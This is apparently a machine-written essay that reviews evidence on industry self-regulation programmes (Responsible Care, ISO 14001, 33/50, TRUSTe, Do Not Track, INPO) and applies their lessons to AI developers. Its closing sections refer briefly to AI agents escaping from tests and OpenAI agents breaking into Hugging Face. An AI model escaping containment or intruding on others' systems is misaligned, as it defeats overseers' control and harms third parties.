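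The slower improvement is not statistically significant once King and Lenox control for fixed differences between firms, but that test is weak because it relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so the association could truthfully advertise progress, although non-members were making progress too.

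Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The study covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used a method designed to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. It predicted each company's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. Local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for instance, might persuade the company to join, but should not directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes.

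The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey also reaches Louisiana. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version covering 2,735 plants, found no average reduction in pollution relative to a plant's workforce, and found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in only some calculations.

King and Lenox suggest how a safety programme might worsen its members' safety performance. Membership works like insurance because a company accused of negligence can reply that it followed accepted practice. If joining also reduces pressure from campaigners and regulators, the company has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. An AI developer that commissions an audit mainly for its legal defence could likewise spend less on safety.

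Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15 per cent of the same baseline. Both methods showed a benefit, but the estimates of its size differ widely. Companies may have had a stronger incentive to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion destroys their own property and makes the news, while neighbours may never notice the emissions.

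### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required all its members to hire accredited outside auditors and complete an audit by the end of 2007. This should have been a good test of whether outside audits can make a weak programme effective.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, looking at members and non-members of a voluntary program before and after it introduced third-party certification. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Chemical accidents are rare and emissions vary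 a lot from year to year, so a small benefit could have gone undetected in both studies, though a large one would have been less likely to.

The auditors confirmed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the standard did not limit how much the company could emit. The programme also had less left to improve as government rules expanded. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft of the certification study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reports that these rules covered 13 per cent of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. It also cites a finding from 2000 that the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance.

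### ISO 14001 and the 33/50 programme

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, dates from 1996 and works much like ISO/IEC 42001, the later standard for managing AI. A factory reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibilities and plans how to correct problems, and an outside auditor usually checks the result. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on pollution. In the early years, setting up and auditing the system cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

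The results for American factories were better. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, of which 151 had a certificate by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification cut the time a facility spent in breach of air-pollution rules by about 25 days a year. Most of that figure comes from their adjustment for the kinds of factory that seek a certificate. Before the adjustment, certified facilities were in breach 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of only about four days a year. They also lacked data on other voluntary programmes that might explain some of the reduction.

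*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities, found that those certified to ISO 14001 also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Later evidence is mixed. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019), a study of American makers of transport equipment, concluded that certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that small firms and off-site pollution might need other measures. In Mexico, regulators fined certified plants as often as similar uncertified plants.

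Responsible Care modelled its 2005 certification on ISO 14001 and gained nothing measurable, so outside audits alone cannot explain why ISO 14001 did better. The surrounding law may matter more. American factories already had to obey detailed air-pollution rules, and a management system could help them notice a breach before an inspector did. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect depends on how strict a country's regulations are. Potoski and Prakash had cautioned in 2005 that they did not expect voluntary rules to replace mandatory ones.

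Unlike Responsible Care, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme had a numerical target. In 1991 the agency asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join, dropping out or failing to cut their own emissions, and the main reward for taking part was good publicity. The agency announced that the country had reached the 50 per cent target a year early.

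The agency measured these reductions from 1988, so three years of progress counted towards the target before any company could join. Researchers still disagree about how much the programme itself contributed. Khanna and Damon (1999) found that it led to significant reductions, but *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) notes a later argument that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time that affected everyone.

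*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined a voluntary pollution-reduction program. A facility's own commitment was not associated with lower emissions. However, if a company's pledge led it to clean up all its plants, those without their own commitment would have improved too, and comparing the two groups would not reveal the benefit. Bi and Khanna (2009), who also included facilities of companies that never joined, did find a reduction in emissions.

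*Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* uses 33/50 as one of its cases and argues that people have tended to overstate what such programmes achieve. The total reduction in emissions is easy to publish, but economists took two decades to work out how much of it would have happened anyway, even with better data than anyone has about AI.

### How a weak seal attracts the wrong firms

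Websites began displaying privacy seals in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission was deciding whether to regulate online privacy. TRUSTe issued the best-known seal. A site paid up to $7,999 a year, largely assessed its own practices, and could then display the seal. In 1999 the commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

A seal is informative only if:

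share of trustworthy sites that have it > share of untrustworthy sites that have it

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the TRUSTe seal was a sign of a trustworthy site, using data on about half a million popular websites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on isolated computers to check for spyware. About 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it less if it had the seal. Edelman published the same finding in a journal article, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

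The explanation is that a dubious shop can gain more from a seal than a trusted one. Suppose the seal costs $8,000 a year. Displaying it might earn a trusted shop $5,000 in extra profit, and a dubious shop that usually scares customers away $20,000. If the certifier barely checks, only the dubious shop buys the seal. If the certifier instead requires the dubious shop to spend $30,000 on reforms before it can pass, that shop no longer gains by buying the seal. The trusted shop may then find the fee worthwhile, because customers learn that the seal is hard to get.

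Membership lists from earlier years suggest that TRUSTe's seal declined in this way. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour between those dates and the tests.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. The first point is fair, since a site can send a lot of junk mail without breaking its privacy policy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But mistakes by SiteAdvisor would explain the gap only if they were more common for certified sites. Edelman tested one possible source of such a bias. SiteAdvisor had more possible reasons to mark down sites with downloads or sign-up forms, so he looked only at those sites, and the gap remained.

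TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because refusing a site meant losing its fee. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

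BBBOnLine, a rival to TRUSTe, examined applicants more carefully. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample failed the tests, but 287 sites are too few to show that they were safer than average. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before it stopped accepting applications, while TRUSTe stayed in business.

### The failure of Do Not Track

Do Not Track let people set their browser to ask every website not to track them. The signal was technically simple, but a site could ignore it. In February 2012, as the White House was calling for privacy legislation, an alliance of online advertisers promised to honour the signal.

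The promise did not define "tracking" or specify who could turn the signal on. A few months later, Microsoft announced that its next browser would send it by default. Advertisers had expected to lose only the few users who looked for the setting, but now stood to lose a large share of all users. The alliance said its members did not have to obey a signal that a browser maker had chosen for the user. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal altogether in 2014. Congress never passed the legislation, and the group writing a common standard closed in 2019 without getting it widely adopted.

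California later made a technically very similar signal, Global Privacy Control, legally binding on many businesses. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that included an allegation that it had ignored the signal.

### Nuclear operators as "hostages of each other"

The most successful example comes from nuclear power, an industry with much more to lose. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

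INPO sends teams to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who are harder to mislead than a general auditor. Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives one another's grades. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in INPO and has used the grades in setting premiums. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, now up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

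INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

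Rees concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. It is hard to tell how much of this decline INPO caused, because every American operator joined, leaving no comparison group. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain much of the improvement. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which years of inspections by both INPO and the commission had missed.

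The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its inspection reports confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO documents from a group that had requested them. Confidentiality lets operators be frank with inspectors, but it also means the public has to trust that someone acts on the findings. That trust is more reasonable when a regulator and an insurer can see the reports.

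### Four conditions, applied to AI

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three ways such schemes break down. The wrong firms may join (adverse selection), members may stop trying after joining (moral hazard), and other firms may benefit without joining (free riding). The cases suggest four conditions that limit these problems.

| Scheme | Outside checks | Power to expel | Shared exposure | Threat of law | Result |
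|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Self-assessment; optional peer review from 1996 | Apparently never used for non-compliance | High for accidents | Moderate | No gain on pollution; probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audits of management systems | Little sign of use | High for accidents | Much of the code already law | No measurable further gain |
| ISO 14001 in the US | Audits of management systems | Certificate can lapse | Low | Binding air-pollution rules | Better compliance, by uncertain amounts |
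| 33/50 | Public emissions data | None | Low | Moderate | Disputed |
| TRUSTe | Mostly self-assessment | Two certificates revoked in ten years | Low | Weak after 1999 | Certified sites less trustworthy |
| Do Not Track | None | None | Low | Faded after 2012 | Abandoned |
| INPO | Expert peers and a regulator | Backed by insurance | Very high | A regulator that can close plants | Probably safer plants |

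The seven rows suggest a pattern but are too few to prove it. INPO met all four conditions, so nobody can tell which mattered most. ISO 14001 seems to have helped American factories while meeting only two of the conditions, outside checks and binding law.

**Outside checks.** The September accord's promise of an external auditor comes closest to meeting this condition, but the nearest precedent, Responsible Care, is discouraging. Its auditors checked management systems and had no emissions limit to check against, and the accord's auditors may have only each company's own standards to apply. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was failing only because the law made every large plant report its emissions. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, because developers do not have to publish comparable yearly figures, such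 as how often their agents escape from tests.

Expulsion deters a company only if membership is valuable. A nuclear operator that left INPO would put its insurance at risk. An AI developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose little that its customers would notice, and the accord has no procedure for removing anyone. The standards body that Demis Hassabis has proposed could make expulsion a stronger deterrent, but only with legal backing. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules limit how harshly a trade association can punish its members.

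AI developers are to some extent exposed to each other's failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission investigated several companies, and advocacy groups sued five. A catastrophe caused by one model would probably bring restrictions on all developers. But developers also profit from each other's failures in a way that nuclear utilities did not. Households in the 1980s could not switch power companies after a bad inspection, so utilities could share safety lessons without helping a competitor take their customers. A dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in minutes.

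A mutual insurance scheme could increase AI developers' shared exposure by requiring every signer to contribute after a disaster at any one of them. Each would then have a financial reason to care about the others' safeguards. The contributions would still be hard to set, because insurers have decades of data on nuclear reactors and almost none on frontier models.

*Tuck School of Business' The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The accord's signers face little threat of federal regulation in the US, and state fines are small. AI's closest equivalent to the regulator that backs INPO is the European Commission, which can order a model off the European market. But the Commission has no formal role in the accord and would not automatically receive an American auditor's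 report.

International competition does not necessarily rule out self-regulation. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide association, and they have inspected one another's plants since. Chinese and American AI developers could in principle do the same. They would reveal more to their competitors, however, because an engineer who inspects an unreleased model might learn how to build it, whereas visiting a foreign reactor teaches an engineer little that would win customers at home.

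Nuclear inspectors also had a good idea what to look for. Reactors changed slowly, engineers understood the main ways they could fail, and a team from a well-run plant could show a worse plant what to do. No AI developer handles the field's hardest problems well enough to do the same for the others. OpenAI says every major laboratory has the problem behind its escapes. If so, inspectors borrowed from those laboratories would have no solution to teach.
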